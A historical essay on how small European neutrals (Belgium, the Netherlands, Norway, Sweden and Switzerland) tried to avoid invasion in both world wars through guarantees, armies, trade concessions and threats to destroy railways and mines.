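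The Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Belgium*, an official account published by the government in exile in 1941, attributes the change of policy partly to domestic politics. According to its chapter *The International Situation of Belgium Before the Conflict*, a bill to lengthen military service met strong opposition because much of the public thought that Belgium's commitments could draw it into distant wars. King Leopold III tried to remove that fear in his *Speech by the King to the Council of Ministers* (14 October 1936), arguing for a policy that was "solely and exclusively Belgian". He said that even a purely defensive alliance would not help enough, because the invader would reach Belgium before the ally did. Intervention by friendly countries might eventually win the war, but Belgium would be in ruins by then.

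His speech seems to have worked at home, since parliament extended military service to seventeen months in early 1937. It caused alarm abroad. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Leopold's Speech* (1936) pointed out that France and Britain would have to plan without Belgian ports, airfields and frontier fortifications while Belgium remained neutral.

In the *Franco-British Declaration of April 24th, 1937*, Britain and France released Belgium from its obligations to them but kept their promise to assist it. In the *German Declaration of October 13th, 1937*, Germany promised to respect Belgian territory unless Belgium took part in military action against it. Belgium now had guarantees from all three powers and had given none in return, as Butler points out in *Belgium Deserts its Wife*. Beyens had wanted much the same from the Allies.

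Germany's 1937 assurance to Belgium was worthless. On 23 May 1939 Hitler told his commanders that Germany must seize the Belgian and Dutch air bases and ignore declarations of neutrality (Wight and Yost, 2023, *Switzerland, the Low Countries, and Scandinavia in The World in March 1939*). Three months later, the German ambassador in Brussels repeated the assurance to the king.

### Why Belgium would not admit Allied troops

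Britain and France declared war on Germany over Poland on 3 September 1939, which removed most of the guarantee's remaining deterrent effect. In 1914, the invasion of Belgium had brought Britain into the war against Germany, but now Germany was already fighting both Western guarantors.

Belgium relied on its own army instead. *Belgium and the European Conflict*, a chapter of the official account, puts the mobilised force at about 600,000 men, or 46 per cent of all men between twenty and forty. They were to hold a forward line along the Albert Canal and the Meuse until British and French troops reached the main line between Antwerp and Namur. The planners expected those troops to reach it on the third day.

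On 10 January 1940, a German aircraft came down near Mechelen-sur-Meuse carrying plans for an offensive across Belgium. The Belgians warned Britain and France but still would not let the Allied armies in. Floyd, in a popular history of the incident, says Belgium admitted only a few British officers in plain clothes to reconnoitre. Janssens, in *België in januari 1940*, finds that Belgium refused to resume formal staff talks, although military attachés continued to pass on information.

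The Belgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs defends the refusal on several grounds. Allied troops could not have gone beyond the Antwerp–Namur line, so inviting them would have meant giving up half the country. The German army was already at the border and would have attacked at once. Germany could also have cited the exception in its 1937 declaration and blamed Belgium for the war.

Belgian leaders also had reason to doubt that their guarantors' interests matched their own. Janssens cites a note of November 1939 in which the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, saw great value in advancing into Belgium because it would keep the fighting out of France and protect French industry in the north. The Belgian defence minister had come to believe that a German attack would benefit the Allies more than it harmed them.

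### The campaign of May 1940

Germany attacked on 10 May without an ultimatum. *How the Belgian Army Defended the Territory*, from the same official account, describes how bombers destroyed more than half of the Belgian air force on the ground. Troops landed in gliders on the roof of Eben-Emael, the fort covering the bridges over the Albert Canal, and disabled its guns with explosives. Other airborne troops captured two of the bridges intact, and the fort fell the next day.

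Britain and France kept their promise. The first British troops reached the river Dyle, east of Brussels, that evening, and the Belgians held their forward positions long enough for the main Allied armies to move up. But on 13 May German forces crossed the Meuse at Sedan, in France, and opened the way for massed armoured divisions. To avoid encirclement, the Allied command ordered a retreat from the Antwerp–Namur line on 15 May, before the Germans had seriously tested it. The Germans reached the Channel coast on 20 May and cut off the Belgians, the British and part of the French army.

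The Belgian army fought its last major battle on the river Lys from 24 May. On 27 May, with the army's reserves used up, Leopold asked for terms. Hitler demanded unconditional surrender, and the fighting stopped early on 28 May. The French prime minister accused Leopold of betraying the Allies. The official account stresses that Leopold had warned them for days that his army was near collapse, and the accusation was a strong motive for stressing this.

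### Would an open alliance have done better?

Critics argue that Belgian neutrality ruined the joint defence. French and British commanders could not inspect the ground properly, train with the Belgians or settle which positions each army would hold. In the Ardennes, Belgian units blocked roads and withdrew towards Namur while French cavalry arrived from the south, so neither helped the other much in slowing the German armour. From 1936, France also had to plan its defences without knowing whether it could use Belgian territory in time.

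The main defence of Belgian policy is that an open alliance would have divided the country. The Senate approved neutrality in April 1940 by 131 votes to 3, with two abstentions, and the government doubted it could unite the country behind any other policy. A divided Belgium might have had a smaller army, and an alliance might have provoked an earlier attack. Palo doubts that Belgium would have been safer with allies in either war, and thinks only an unequivocal British commitment to stand up to Germany might have weakened the case for neutrality in the 1930s.

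The course of the campaign largely supports Palo. Better co-ordination in Belgium would not have closed the gap at Sedan, and moving more troops into Belgium would have put more of them inside the German trap. But the official account goes too far in claiming that an earlier invitation to the Allies would have changed nothing. In January the German plan still sent the main attack through Belgium, where the best Allied armies would have been waiting. Hitler changed the plan after the Mechelen crash, and HistoryNet blames the French command for failing to adapt. An invitation that month might have led to a more even battle, though one fought on Belgian soil and harmful to Belgium.

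Britain honoured the guarantee both times, but it did not prevent either invasion. In 1914 it helped bring a united Britain into the war at once, which strengthened the coalition that restored Belgium four years later. It achieved less in 1940, when Britain was already at war and fought on mainly for its own survival. The coalition that freed Belgium in 1944 also included the United States, which had never given Belgium a guarantee.

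## Trading with both sides: the neutrals that stayed out in 1914–1918

The Netherlands had no treaty guarantee like Belgium's, yet in August 1914 the German armies marched around it on their way into Belgium. Part of the reason was trade. A belligerent that invades a neutral loses whatever it was gaining from that country's neutrality, such as food, credit or a stretch of border that the enemy cannot cross. If *t* is the value of all this, and *G* and *r* are again the attacker's gain and the cost of local resistance, invasion pays only if

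*G* > *r* + *t*.

A neutral can raise *t* by making itself more useful. But it must deter both sides at once, and the goods that one side values help that side fight the other.

Suppose a neutral country has 100 units of food to spare. Germany will leave the neutral alone if it receives at least 40 units, and Britain will leave it alone if no more than half of its food exports go to Germany. Sending 50 units to each satisfies both. If the surplus then falls to 60, an even split gives Germany only 30, which is too little. The neutral can now satisfy both sides only by exporting 80 units, including 20 that its own people need. These numbers are invented, but the Dutch were in much the same position by 1917.

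### Why Germany went around the Netherlands

Schlieffen's 1905 plan sent German troops through the Dutch province of Limburg. According to *The Art of Staying Neutral* (Abbenhuis, 2006), this route would have avoided the forts at Liège and given the Germans five more railway lines into Belgium. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped the idea in 1908.

One of his reasons was the Dutch army, which had about 200,000 men. *Bullying the Neutrals* (2013), a chapter in a volume edited by Roger Chickering and Stig Förster, describes a German study of 1907–8 that concluded the Dutch were no match for the German army but could delay it for a critical period. Britain might also have responded to an invasion by attacking up the river Schelde towards Antwerp.

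Moltke's other reason was economic. He was not sure France would fall quickly, and in a long war the British navy would blockade Germany. A neutral Netherlands could then serve as a "windpipe" for imports. Rotterdam was already the second most valuable port of entry for Germany's overseas goods. Moltke therefore made the attack on France harder so that Germany could still import goods through the Netherlands if the attack failed.

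Trading with both sides worked well for two years. The Netherlands supplied about half of Germany's agricultural imports in 1915 and 1916. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, claimed that this trade allowed Germany to keep fighting on two fronts until the end of 1916.

The British had the opposite problem, because Dutch neutrality weakened their blockade. In December 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, concluded that the Netherlands should be either a friend, whose imports Britain could limit, or an enemy, whose ports it could close. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the navy, wrote in September 1914 that war with the Dutch would be better for the navy than their neutrality.

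But Britain had entered the war in the name of Belgian neutrality and could hardly violate Dutch neutrality itself. It also expected Germany to overrun the Netherlands before a British landing could succeed, which would have given the Germans more ports on the North Sea and airfields within reach of England. Britain therefore valued Dutch neutrality mainly because it kept the Germans out. The British also ran a large part of their intelligence work from the Netherlands.

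### An army that stayed mobilised

The Dutch government relied on its army as well as on trade. The chief of the general staff, General C. J. Snijders, believed the army could deter an invasion only if it mobilised before its neighbours did. The government ordered general mobilisation on 31 July 1914, a day before Germany did. Kruizinga and colleagues note that the Dutch kept the army mobilised for the whole war, though with generous leave, while Denmark and Switzerland sent some troops home.

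Snijders knew that his army could not hold out for long against either side, but the Dutch could also use it to send signals. On 29 March 1916 Germany warned them that Britain was about to land in Zeeland, the coastal province at the mouth of the Schelde. The Dutch had no evidence of this, but they cancelled all leave, which enlarged the army by a tenth overnight, and told the Allies that this was a response to a possible Allied threat. Germany withdrew the warning on 2 April, having got the proof it wanted that the Dutch would defend the coast on its flank. The Dutch government never told parliament that the alarm had been false.

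The Dutch army may also have protected the country's ships for a time. Abbenhuis reports that in August 1916 German leaders postponed a campaign of unrestricted submarine warfare (attacks on merchant ships without warning). They feared it might bring the Netherlands or Denmark into the war while their reserves were committed in Romania. After Romania's defeat, they moved troops to the Dutch border and began the campaign in February 1917.

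Neutrality also made the Dutch army less effective. 1914-1918-Online's *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)* explains that the government would not let the army prepare openly against a single enemy, because that would have meant choosing a side. The army had to plan for an attack from either direction while spending much of its time on border checks, refugees and interned soldiers.

### The Netherlands Overseas Trust

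The first serious conflict over trade began within weeks. On 22 August 1914 Britain asked the Dutch government to guarantee that no imported contraband, meaning goods useful for war, would reach Germany. The Netherlands risked losing essential overseas imports, including grain, if it refused. But agreeing would mean helping Britain blockade Germany and breaking an 1868 convention that obliged the Dutch to let goods move freely along the Rhine.

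The trade minister, M. W. F. Treub, and the banker C. J. K. van Aalst proposed a company of private businessmen that could give Britain the assurances the government could not. They founded it on 24 November 1914 as the Netherlands Overseas Trust. 1914-1918-Online's *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014) describes how it worked. An importer signed a contract promising not to sell the goods on to Germany or its allies, and paid a sizeable deposit. The goods went to the Trust, and the Allies let them through the blockade once the ship had stopped at a British port for inspection.

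The Trust fined importers who broke their word. Lord Robert Cecil, a British minister, confirmed in parliament that the Trust regularly sent the Foreign Office lists of the firms it had fined (Hansard, 1916). The Trust also refused its guarantees to merchants whom the Allies had blacklisted.

Kruizinga and colleagues show that the Dutch foreign minister had signed a secret agreement with the British commercial attaché vouching for the directors' "standing and good faith", although the government officially had nothing to do with any of this. The directors also benefited from the arrangement. They persuaded the Allies to exempt some luxury goods from the Dutch East Indies, such as coffee and tobacco, which Dutch firms sold to Germany at a large profit.

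Germany complained, with some justification, that the Trust was a British puppet. But it could tolerate the arrangement because the Trust controlled only what came in by sea. If the Dutch could eat imported food, they could sell more of their own to Germany. German prices were so high that Dutch farmers sold as much as they could. Abbenhuis reports that by 1915 the Dutch were exporting three times as much meat, dairy produce, eggs and potatoes as in 1913.

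Smuggling was the weak point. The Trust estimated that the authorities caught about a tenth of smuggled goods, and later historians think the share was even smaller. A border guard could earn 50 to 100 guilders for letting one horse across, while a conscript earned less than two guilders a day. In October 1915 Britain threatened to blockade the Netherlands as strictly as it blockaded Germany unless the Dutch brought the smuggling under control. The government tightened border controls, and by the summer of 1918 it had trained 6,000 soldiers as temporary customs officers.

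### Dividing a shrinking surplus

Britain soon wanted to limit what the Dutch sold from their own farms as well. In June 1916 it forced them into an agreement that reserved part of their agricultural exports for Britain. The same month the Royal Navy took about 150 Dutch fishing vessels into British harbours and held them until the two sides agreed on a quota for the catch. When Dutch exporters kept selling to Germany, Britain threatened a full blockade and obtained a stricter agreement in November. In December the Dutch signed a similar agreement with Germany, which accepted less than it had been getting because it needed whatever food it could obtain.

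Food shortages made these agreements harder to keep. After February 1917 few Dutch ships left port because the sea was too dangerous. The United States, until then the most powerful neutral, entered the war in April and stopped exporting food, fertiliser and animal feed to the neutrals next to Germany. Without feed and fertiliser, Dutch farms produced less. Germany still demanded a tonne of food for every tonne of coal, steel or timber it supplied, and whenever the Dutch shipped food to Germany, they had to offer Britain a share.

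The Dutch public suffered as a result. In 1917 the government exported potatoes to both sides in exchange for coal, and hungry crowds in Amsterdam rioted. By September 1918 the government was rationing 55 kinds of food and raw material. National output had fallen to 81 per cent of its 1913 level. Many Dutch investors also lost their savings when Russia cancelled its foreign debts in 1918.

Abbenhuis cites a shipping insurers' count of 1,189 Dutch sailors and fishermen lost at sea from 1915 to the end of the war. Kruizinga and colleagues put the country's war dead only in the hundreds. The insurers' figure may include some ordinary accidents, but the peacetime average was only 31 deaths a year, so the war probably killed about a thousand Dutch sailors and fishermen.

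### The ships and the gravel, spring 1918

By early 1918 many Dutch merchant ships lay idle in American and British ports. The United States would not let them leave unless the Dutch sent ships of similar size in return. In January the Dutch offered the Americans the use of 500,000 tonnes of shipping, provided it carried no war materials and stayed out of the German danger zones. Germany replied that it would sink Dutch ships leaving home waters, which made the deal impossible to carry out. On 20 and 21 March the Allies seized 137 Dutch ships, about a third of the merchant fleet. They justified this under angary, an almost forgotten rule that lets a belligerent requisition neutral property within its territory.

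Germany demanded compensation, and its main demands concerned a dispute over sand and gravel dating from 1915. German barges carried both through the Netherlands to occupied Belgium. The Dutch could allow this if the material was for roads and houses, but not if it was for fortifications. The quantities had quadrupled after the war began, so the Allies doubted that all of it was for peaceful use. Two Dutch engineers reported that the German army had used some of it in its trenches but no longer did so. In 1917 the Allies took samples from captured concrete bunkers, and these suggested that much of the concrete came from quarries on the Rhine.

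The Dutch stopped the traffic in August 1917, but under German pressure let another 370,000 tonnes through in September. Britain retaliated by cutting the Netherlands off from British telegraph cables, which carried most Dutch communication with the colonies and the rest of the world. Britain restored the connection in February 1918.

After the Allies seized the ships, Germany demanded more food exports and free passage to Belgium for war materials and even troops. Agreeing would have made the Netherlands a German supply route, but refusing seemed likely to lead to war. The Netherlands and Germany reached an agreement in four steps.

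1. The Dutch said they were willing to negotiate if Germany held off from war and the Allies promised not to retaliate.
2. On 19 April Germany gave up its demand to move weapons, but still wanted to send clothing and food to its army and to move sand and gravel without conditions.
3. Germany moved two divisions closer to the border and threatened to stop coal deliveries. It also softened its terms further, accepting that no military materials would cross and promising that the sand and gravel were for civilian use.
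4. On 26 April the Allies agreed to tolerate Dutch concessions, even ones that compromised Dutch neutrality. The Dutch accepted the German terms the next day.

From May the barges passed unchecked, carrying up to 1.6 million tonnes a year. Everyone involved must have known that a promise of civilian use was worth little if no one could verify it. The Allies accepted the deal because Germany had just broken through on the western front and they had no troops to spare for the Netherlands. Germany was using its own reserves in that offensive, so it did not want another front either.

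This was the closest the Netherlands came to war. Abbenhuis thinks it fairly certain that Germany would have attacked if the Dutch had refused to compromise. By then *t* had fallen for both sides, since the Dutch had little left to sell. They escaped attack mainly because Germany and the Allies each had more urgent uses for their armies.

The Dutch had kept out of the war, but they no longer controlled their trade. Since late 1917 the belligerents had in effect decided where Dutch farmers could sell. In April 1918 the government announced a naval convoy to the East Indies to recover some dignity, but Britain delayed it until July and insisted on a veto over its goods and passengers. The navy minister resigned in disgust. The economic damage didn't last. Kruizinga and colleagues report that Dutch output per head grew more between 1913 and 1921 than that of Germany, the western Allies or the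 other European neutrals.

### Norway, the "neutral ally"

The historian Olav Riste called Norway "the neutral ally" in the title of his 1965 book on its relations with the belligerents. Norway was legally neutral, but most of its ships that sailed to warring countries worked for the Allies, and its merchant fleet was one of the largest in the world. Norway also depended on imports that the British navy could stop, so leaning towards Britain was the safer choice, provided that Germany did not treat this as an act of war.

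Britain first used money to limit Norway's trade with Germany. In August 1916 it agreed to buy most of Norway's fish, leaving about 15 per cent for Germany. A second agreement that month was meant to keep copper and pyrites, an ore used in making explosives, away from German industry, but the two governments disagreed over what it covered. In December Britain stopped exporting coal to Norway. It resumed exports only in February 1917, after a bitterly cold winter and Norwegian concessions.

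In October 1916, after Germany had sunk a growing number of Norwegian ships, Norway closed its territorial waters to belligerent submarines by decree. Germany protested so strongly that Norwegian leaders feared war, and they softened the decree in January 1917. The dispute was probably Norway's most dangerous moment of the war. But Germany had a good reason not to attack, because a hostile Norway could have offered Britain naval bases close to German submarine routes.

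In 1917 Norwegian shipowners agreed to let Britain charter a large part of their fleet in return for a steady supply of coal. Norwegian crews suffered heavily as a result. Abbenhuis puts Norway's losses at 793 vessels, against 241 for Denmark and 185 for Sweden. About 2,000 Norwegian sailors died, from a country of some 2.5 million people. Relative to population, that is around four times the Dutch loss. Some shipowners and speculators became very rich, while most families faced high prices and, from early 1918, bread rationing.

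Norway conceded more to the Allies as Germany weakened. In April 1918 it accepted limits on its exports to Germany in exchange for American food. That autumn, under Allied pressure, it mined its own waters near the island of Karmøy, where German submarines had been slipping past the Allied minefield across the North Sea. The mines closed this route only weeks before the armistice.

### Sweden: iron ore, transit and hunger

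Sweden had more bargaining power. Germany needed its iron ore, and the Allies needed its railways to send goods to Russia after Turkey closed the Black Sea route. As Abbenhuis explains, Sweden could respond to Allied limits on its trade with Germany by holding up goods bound for Russia. The Allies had to tolerate the ore exports as long as they needed the route through Sweden.

Sweden's prime minister, Hjalmar Hammarskjöld, was a lawyer who insisted on his country's right to trade with everyone. An appendix to *Nelson's history of the war*, published during the war, mentions that Britain had agreements with merchants' bodies in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Switzerland, similar to its agreement with the Dutch Trust. Hammarskjöld disliked such agreements, and a Swedish law of 1916 restricted them. That summer Sweden mined a channel in its waters that Allied ships had been using to leave the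 Baltic, which pleased Germany and angered Britain.

This policy preserved more independence than the Dutch one did, but it left Sweden short of food. The 1916 harvest was poor, imports were falling, and bread rationing began in January 1917. Swedish negotiators brought back a draft trade agreement from London, but Hammarskjöld rejected it. He left office in March with the nickname "Hungerskjöld". Hunger demonstrations spread across the country that spring, and in some towns crowds forced shopkeepers to sell food at lower prices.

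Revolution in Russia then took away Sweden's best bargaining tool. In May 1918 a new Swedish government reached an agreement with the Allies. Sweden chartered 400,000 tonnes of shipping to them and limited its ore exports to Germany, and in return it could import grain and other supplies. Germany disliked the agreement but still received a large amount of ore.

Sweden was most tempted to fight in 1915, when Germany raised the possibility of an alliance against Russia. Some conservatives and officers were keen, partly because they hoped to free Finland from Russian rule. The government refused, and most Swedes did not want war. In early 1918 Sweden sent a small force to the Åland islands, between Sweden and Finland, and German troops landed there soon afterwards. The Swedes withdrew that spring rather than contest the islands.

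### Switzerland: two trusts and divided loyalties

After Italy joined the Allies in May 1915, belligerents surrounded Switzerland. Almost all of its coal came from Germany and most of its grain came through Allied ports, so it needed terms with both sides. In the autumn of 1915 the Swiss set up an import-control society, the Société Suisse de Surveillance Économique, to assure the Allies that their goods would not reach Germany. According to 1914-1918-Online, the Dutch Trust inspired the society but was more independent of its own government. A separate office in Zurich gave Germany similar assurances about German goods. As coal became scarce, Germany also made the Swiss lend it money in return for deliveries.

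The most serious threats to Swiss neutrality came from inside the country. In a letter of July 1915, the army's commander, General Ulrich Wille, who had close ties to Germany, suggested that it might be a good time to enter the war on the German side. The government did not follow his advice. Two colonels on the general staff had been passing secret bulletins to the German and Austrian military attachés. A military court acquitted them in February 1916, which outraged French-speaking Switzerland. The army later disciplined them. In June 1917 the foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, had to resign after secretly trying to help arrange peace between Germany and Russia, which the Allies saw as an attempt to free German troops for the western front. His replacement, Gustave Ador, a French-speaking politician from Geneva, calmed both the Allies and the French-speaking Swiss.

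Keeping troops on the frontier cost the Swiss federal government about 1.2 billion francs, much of it borrowed. Conscripts received low pay and no compensation for lost wages, while prices more than doubled. By June 1918 about 692,000 people, a sixth of the population, qualified for emergency food and fuel at reduced prices. In November about 250,000 workers joined a general strike, and the government sent in the army.

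Switzerland never came as close to being invaded as the Netherlands did. The French army drew up plans in case Germany tried to go around French defences through Switzerland, and Swiss officers secretly discussed joint defence with the French. But crossing Switzerland would have meant fighting a mobilised army in difficult terrain, and Germany never seriously attempted it.

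## Deterrence and concessions: how Switzerland and Sweden stayed out in 1939–1945

By the end of June 1940, Germany had invaded all of the five neutrals except Switzerland and Sweden. Germany and Italy surrounded Switzerland except for a stretch of its border with unoccupied France. Sweden lay between Finland and German-occupied Denmark and Norway. Neither Switzerland nor Sweden could have defeated a German invasion alone, but Germany had still not invaded either country when it surrendered in May 1945.

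A small state can make invasion harder with soldiers and fortifications, or make it unnecessary by supplying in peacetime much of what the attacker would otherwise take by force. The condition used earlier, that invasion is worthwhile only if *G* > *r* + *t*, covers both. An army raises *r*, the resources needed to overcome local resistance, and trade raises *t*, the value of what the attacker would lose by invading. Military plans to blow up a mine or a railway tunnel also raise *t*, because they stop an invader from seizing what it had been using or buying.

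*The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson 2011) compares the forces of European states around the start of the war, though the years differ slightly from country to country.

| State | Men under arms | Tanks | Modern aircraft | Invaded by Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 435,000 | None | 200 | No |
| Sweden | 403,000 | None | 257 | No |
| Belgium | 600,000 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 400,000 | None | None | Yes |
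| Norway | 56,000 | None | 24 | Yes |
| Germany | 3,740,000 | 4,700 | 2,564 | – |

Army size cannot explain which countries escaped. Belgium had more men than Switzerland, and the Netherlands had almost as many as Sweden. The Swiss and Swedes did have more modern aircraft, but the Swiss advantage may have been smaller than it looks. The Independent Commission of Experts, usually called the Bergier Commission, reports in *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002) that Switzerland had practically no tanks or military aircraft when the war began. The Swiss parliament set up the commission, chaired by the historian Jean-François Bergier, in December 1996 during an international dispute over Nazi gold and dormant bank accounts, and gave it access to private company archives.

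### The Alpine redoubt

Switzerland mobilised at the start of the war, and its army dug in facing Germany. Its plans relied partly on France. The Independent Commission of Experts reports that from 1938–39 the Swiss and French armies had a secret understanding to work together if Germany attacked Switzerland. The fall of France ended hope of French help and brought German tanks to the western border, where the Swiss had not expected them.

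The army's commander, General Henri Guisan, moved most of his remaining troops into the Alps. On 25 July 1940 he told his officers at the Rütli, the meadow where according to legend the Swiss Confederation began, that the army would go on resisting from a mountain stronghold, the redoubt. If Switzerland were invaded, the army would give up the lowlands, which held most of the country's people, farms and factories.

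The redoubt left an invader almost everything worth having, but it contained the railways between Germany and Italy. Packard (1989), in *The European Neutrals in World War II*, explains that after Italy entered the war in June 1940, the British navy cut off Italy's seaborne coal, and most of the country's coal then had to come through the Swiss tunnels. Raw materials rose from 10 per cent of the traffic in the last year of peace to almost 90 per cent in 1944. The Swiss let Hitler know that they would destroy the Lötschberg, Simplon and St Gotthard tunnels if he invaded. An army in the Alps could protect the demolition crews and then prevent repairs.

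The threat depended on Swiss willingness to carry it out. Soldiers in the redoubt would have had to fight on while German troops occupied their home towns. Morale was poor that summer. An army report of 13 August, cited by the Commission, found that 75 per cent of the troops no longer believed an order to fight would come.

Between July and October, the number of men on active service fell from about 450,000 to 150,000. Nickels (2025), whose essay *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence* covers how four small states dealt with Nazi Germany, thinks this weakened the deterrent. But defending a mountain position took fewer men than defending a long border, and those who went home could return to farms and factories, some of which were soon filling German orders. The Commission adds that military experts, then and now, have mostly seen the redoubt as symbolic.

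### Why Germany never used its invasion plans

After the French armistice, the German general staff told an officer, Otto Wilhelm von Menges, to draft plans for an attack on Switzerland. The plans became known as Operation Tannenbaum. According to Nickels, the first of three drafts proposed surprise attacks from several directions to keep the Swiss from retreating to the mountains. It also aimed to capture the arms works at Solothurn and Oerlikon undamaged. *Swiss Neutrality Examined* (Dreyer and Jesse, 2014) cites the American writer Stephen Halbrook for the figure that some plans called for as many as 500,000 troops.

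| Date in 1940 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | France signs an armistice with Germany |
| Late June | Menges starts on the first draft |
| 25 July | Guisan announces the redoubt |
| 9 August | Switzerland and Germany sign a new economic agreement |
| 26 August | General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, advises Hitler that the Swiss would resist with all their might |
| October | A German military study predicts a rapid Swiss surrender |

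Halbrook's *Target Switzerland* (1998) argues that a nation of armed citizen soldiers deterred Germany. Dreyer and Jesse partly agree. They say the likely losses of men and material deterred the Germans, but they also think the war against the Soviet Union greatly reduced the danger.

Halder's advice is probably the best evidence for Halbrook's view. But Nickels points out that Halder meant the advice to deter Hitler. The general staff was already preparing to invade Britain and also had to think about Gibraltar and French North Africa. It seems not to have wanted another campaign, and Swiss resistance gave it a good argument against one. The deterrent effect was real, though it might not have worked on an attacker with nothing more urgent to do.

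Other German documents weaken Halbrook's argument. Menges assumed in his first draft that Switzerland would eventually give in, and the October study predicted a quick surrender. The Commission thinks this expectation may well have been wrong. But deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so Swiss determination would have done little to deter German planners who doubted it.

Nickels also objects that Yugoslavia posed a similar risk of guerrilla war and Germany invaded it anyway. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because Germany had a strong new reason to invade Yugoslavia and Switzerland gave it no such reason. Germany attacked in April 1941, days after a coup overthrew the Yugoslav government that had just joined the German side. Yugoslavia shows that mountains and armed civilians are not enough to stop a determined attacker, but they may still deter one that is unsure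 whether to invade.

By April 1941 Germany had put the Balkans, and then the Soviet Union, ahead of Switzerland. Guisan repeated the threat to the railways in March 1943, in a private conversation with Walter Schellenberg, a German intelligence officer. Nickels doubts that the warning swayed Hitler, partly because it may never have reached him and Germany had other routes to Italy. But Allied bombers heavily attacked the main alternative, the Brenner line through Austria, later in the war, so the Swiss tunnels were probably worth more to Germany than Nickels allows.

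### Swiss exports, credit and gold

Switzerland grew only about half of its food and depended on Germany for most of its coal. In the summer of 1940 Germany put economic pressure on the Swiss, and the agreement of 9 August tied the two economies more closely. Even Rudolf Minger, the minister who had championed rearmament in 1936, now wanted to replace lost arms sales to the Western powers with sales to Germany. From 1940 to 1944, 84 per cent of Swiss munitions exports went to Axis countries, according to Swissinfo's report on the Commission's studies.

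Germany bought much of this on credit. The two countries used a clearing system, in which importers paid into an account in their own country and that account paid local exporters. When Germany bought more than it sold, the Swiss account ran short. The Swiss government then advanced the difference, in effect lending Germany the money to buy Swiss goods. In August 1940 it agreed to advance up to 150 million francs, and a year later it raised the limit to 850 million. In a VoxEU summary of his research, Golson puts the unpaid balance in 1945 at nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP.

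The gold trade also helped Germany pay foreign suppliers, who were reluctant to accept German marks but would take Swiss francs. Germany sold gold to the Swiss National Bank and used the francs to buy raw materials from countries such as Portugal. The bank bought 1.2 billion francs' worth, about $280 million at wartime prices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Swiss Knew Nazi Gold Stolen* (1998). Germany had taken some of this gold from the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands, which had also been neutral until Germany invaded them.

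Whether trade could protect Switzerland depended on what Germany would have lost by invading. An invader can seize factories, as Germany did in 1939 when it took over the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia and gained nearly 300 good tanks at once. But foreign confidence in the Swiss franc would hardly have survived a German occupation, and Germany would also have lost the Swiss diplomats who looked after its citizens and prisoners in enemy countries. Heinrich Homberger, who led the main Swiss business federation, said in March 1941 that Germany was interested in Switzerland only "as a free and willing partner", which was probably true at least for finance and diplomacy.

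The Commission's work overlaps with Halbrook's, although historians often contrast the two. In the Commission's account, Swiss strategy after the fall of France combined economic co-operation and political civility with continued military readiness. The Commission complains that after 1945 the Swiss remembered the army and barely acknowledged the economic side of national defence. It emphasises business partly because parliament had asked it to trace assets and gold.

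Not every sale to Germany was a concession made for Swiss safety, either. The Commission found that officials thought about trade mainly in terms of supplies and jobs, and gave little thought to whether some of it served private firms more than the country. The government rationed food and controlled rents, but it left major financial transactions largely unregulated. A state that was deliberately using such transactions to protect itself would probably have watched them more closely.

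The Allies tolerated some of this trade because Switzerland was useful to them too. Dreyer and Jesse valued the smuggling trade with Britain at about £1.8 million by late 1944. But from the spring of 1943 until the end of that year, the Allies cut off Switzerland's food supplies from overseas.

### Swedish ore and ball bearings

Germany's main economic interest in Sweden was iron ore. Swedish ore was about 60 per cent iron, roughly twice as rich as most German ore. Ships carried it from Swedish ports on the Baltic in summer and from the ice-free Norwegian port of Narvik in winter. Sweden sold Germany around eight to ten million tonnes a year from 1939 to 1943, and about half that in 1944. In 1939 Swedish ore provided roughly two-fifths of the iron in Germany's ore supply. The share fell to about a third after Germany captured the mines of eastern France.

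German leaders disagreed about how much they needed Swedish ore. Before the war, Hermann Göring, who ran the rearmament economy, feared that a strike or an unfriendly government in Sweden would ruin heavy arms production. Hitler later thought that occupied Russia could supply ore instead.

Historians also disagree about how much Sweden's exports mattered to the war. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that Sweden could not have stopped the war by withholding its ore. Golson accepts this but thinks an embargo on ball bearings, which reduce friction in engines and machinery, would probably have altered the war's course. Swedish bearings failed less often than those made in Britain or Germany. Nickels, drawing on a later article by Golson, considers Swedish bearings valuable but replaceable, because other bearings could have been used after months of adjustment.

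Packard says that Sweden explicitly warned Germany that it would destroy its own ore-processing works if invaded. Nickels found private hints but no public threat. Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat, recalled telling German delegates several times that blowing up the power stations on which the mines depended would be "the action of a moment". In April 1943 the bearing manufacturer SKF completed a plan to wreck its own factory if necessary, but Sweden never announced it, which Nickels regards as a missed opportunity. A private warning can deter just as well if it reaches the people who decide, but there is no good evidence that Sweden's hints reached them.

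Sweden also rearmed, after fifteen years of spending very little on its military. Golson puts its spending at $322 million in 1939 and $527 million in 1942, the peak year, both in 1938 dollars. Its forces were therefore weakest in 1940, when the danger was greatest. By the time they were strong, most of the German army was fighting in the Soviet Union.

### German troops on Swedish railways

After Norway surrendered in June 1940, Germany demanded to use Swedish railways to supply its garrison there and take soldiers home on leave. Sweden agreed in July, although the arrangement clearly breached the Hague rules. By the time Sweden ended it in August 1943, German soldiers had made about two million journeys across the country. They were supposed to travel unarmed and in equal numbers in each direction, but the trains still made it much easier for Germany to hold Norway.

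Germany made a more serious demand on 22 June 1941, the day it attacked the Soviet Union. It wanted to send a complete division, with its weapons, across Sweden from Norway to Finland. The Swedish cabinet was divided, and King Gustaf V reportedly hinted that he would abdicate if it refused. Many Swedes sympathised with Finland, which their government had declined to fight for in the winter of 1939–40. After three days the government agreed. About 15,000 men of the 163rd Infantry Division, known as the Engelbrecht Division after its commander, made the journey by rail over the next few weeks. The government described this as a single exception. It turned down a request for a second division that summer, and Germany did not retaliate.

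Belgium refused Germany passage in 1914 and was invaded, while Sweden allowed it in 1941 and stayed out of the war. But Germany demanded far more of Belgium, so the comparison doesn't show that Belgium should have agreed too. In 1914 Germany needed a route for its main armies. In 1941 it wanted to move one division to a secondary front, and it could have used ships instead. Sweden could therefore agree without becoming a battlefield, and refusing might not have led to war either.

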